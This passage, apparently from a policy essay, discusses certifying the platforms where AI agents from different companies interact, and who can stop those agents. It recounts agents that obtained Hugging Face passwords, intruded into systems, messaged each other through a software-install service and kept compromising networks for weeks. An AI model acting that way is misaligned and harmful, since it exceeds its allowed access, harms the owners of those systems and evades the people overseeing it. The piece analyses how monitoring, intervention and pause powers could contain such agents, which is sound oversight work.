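Agents from different companies will often interact on a platform, such as a marketplace, a messaging service or a shared store of files. A certifier could assess the platform without predicting what every agent might do. It could check whether the platform identifies each agent and its owner, keeps agents apart, limits how many messages they can send, and records those messages where agents can't alter them. It could also time how long the operator takes to remove 1,000 agents. These checks are closer to the measurable requirements that worked for UL.

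A certifier would have to define "platform" broadly. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a service for installing software, which its maker had not explicitly designed to keep users from communicating. They also used other channels, although METR believes these carried only a small minority of the relevant messages. If one platform became stricter, agents might move to another that nobody had thought to certify.

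### Who can stop the agents

A certifier can examine a deployment or test a group without watching it afterwards, but somebody still has to notice when the agents change or meet a new group. Monitoring and certified platforms depend even more directly on a person or an automatic control that can watch continuously and intervene. The agents took about three days to go from finding usable passwords for Hugging Face to being locked out of it, so a certifier that visits once a year, or suspends a certificate after a hearing, is much too slow to intervene.

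The company running the agents is best placed to act first, because it can see their reasoning and switch them off. OpenAI had that power on 27 June and did not use it. A company may hesitate to interrupt an expensive experiment, particularly if most of the danger is to others.

No single company could see the whole attack. Hugging Face could see an intruder but not the message board. OpenAI had the message board but did not connect it to the intrusion until a week after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion. Other agents continued to compromise OpenAI's network until 19 July. If the agents had belonged to five developers, each developer might have seen only a few harmless-looking messages.

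A supervisor could require companies to share warnings immediately, order all of them to pause related agents, and decide when the agents may restart. It could not realistically watch every message, so it would rely on developers and platforms to make the first disconnections within minutes. An AI safety institute could write and run drills to test whether they can act that quickly. But unless Parliament or Congress gave it the power to order a pause, it could only ask companies to stop their agents.
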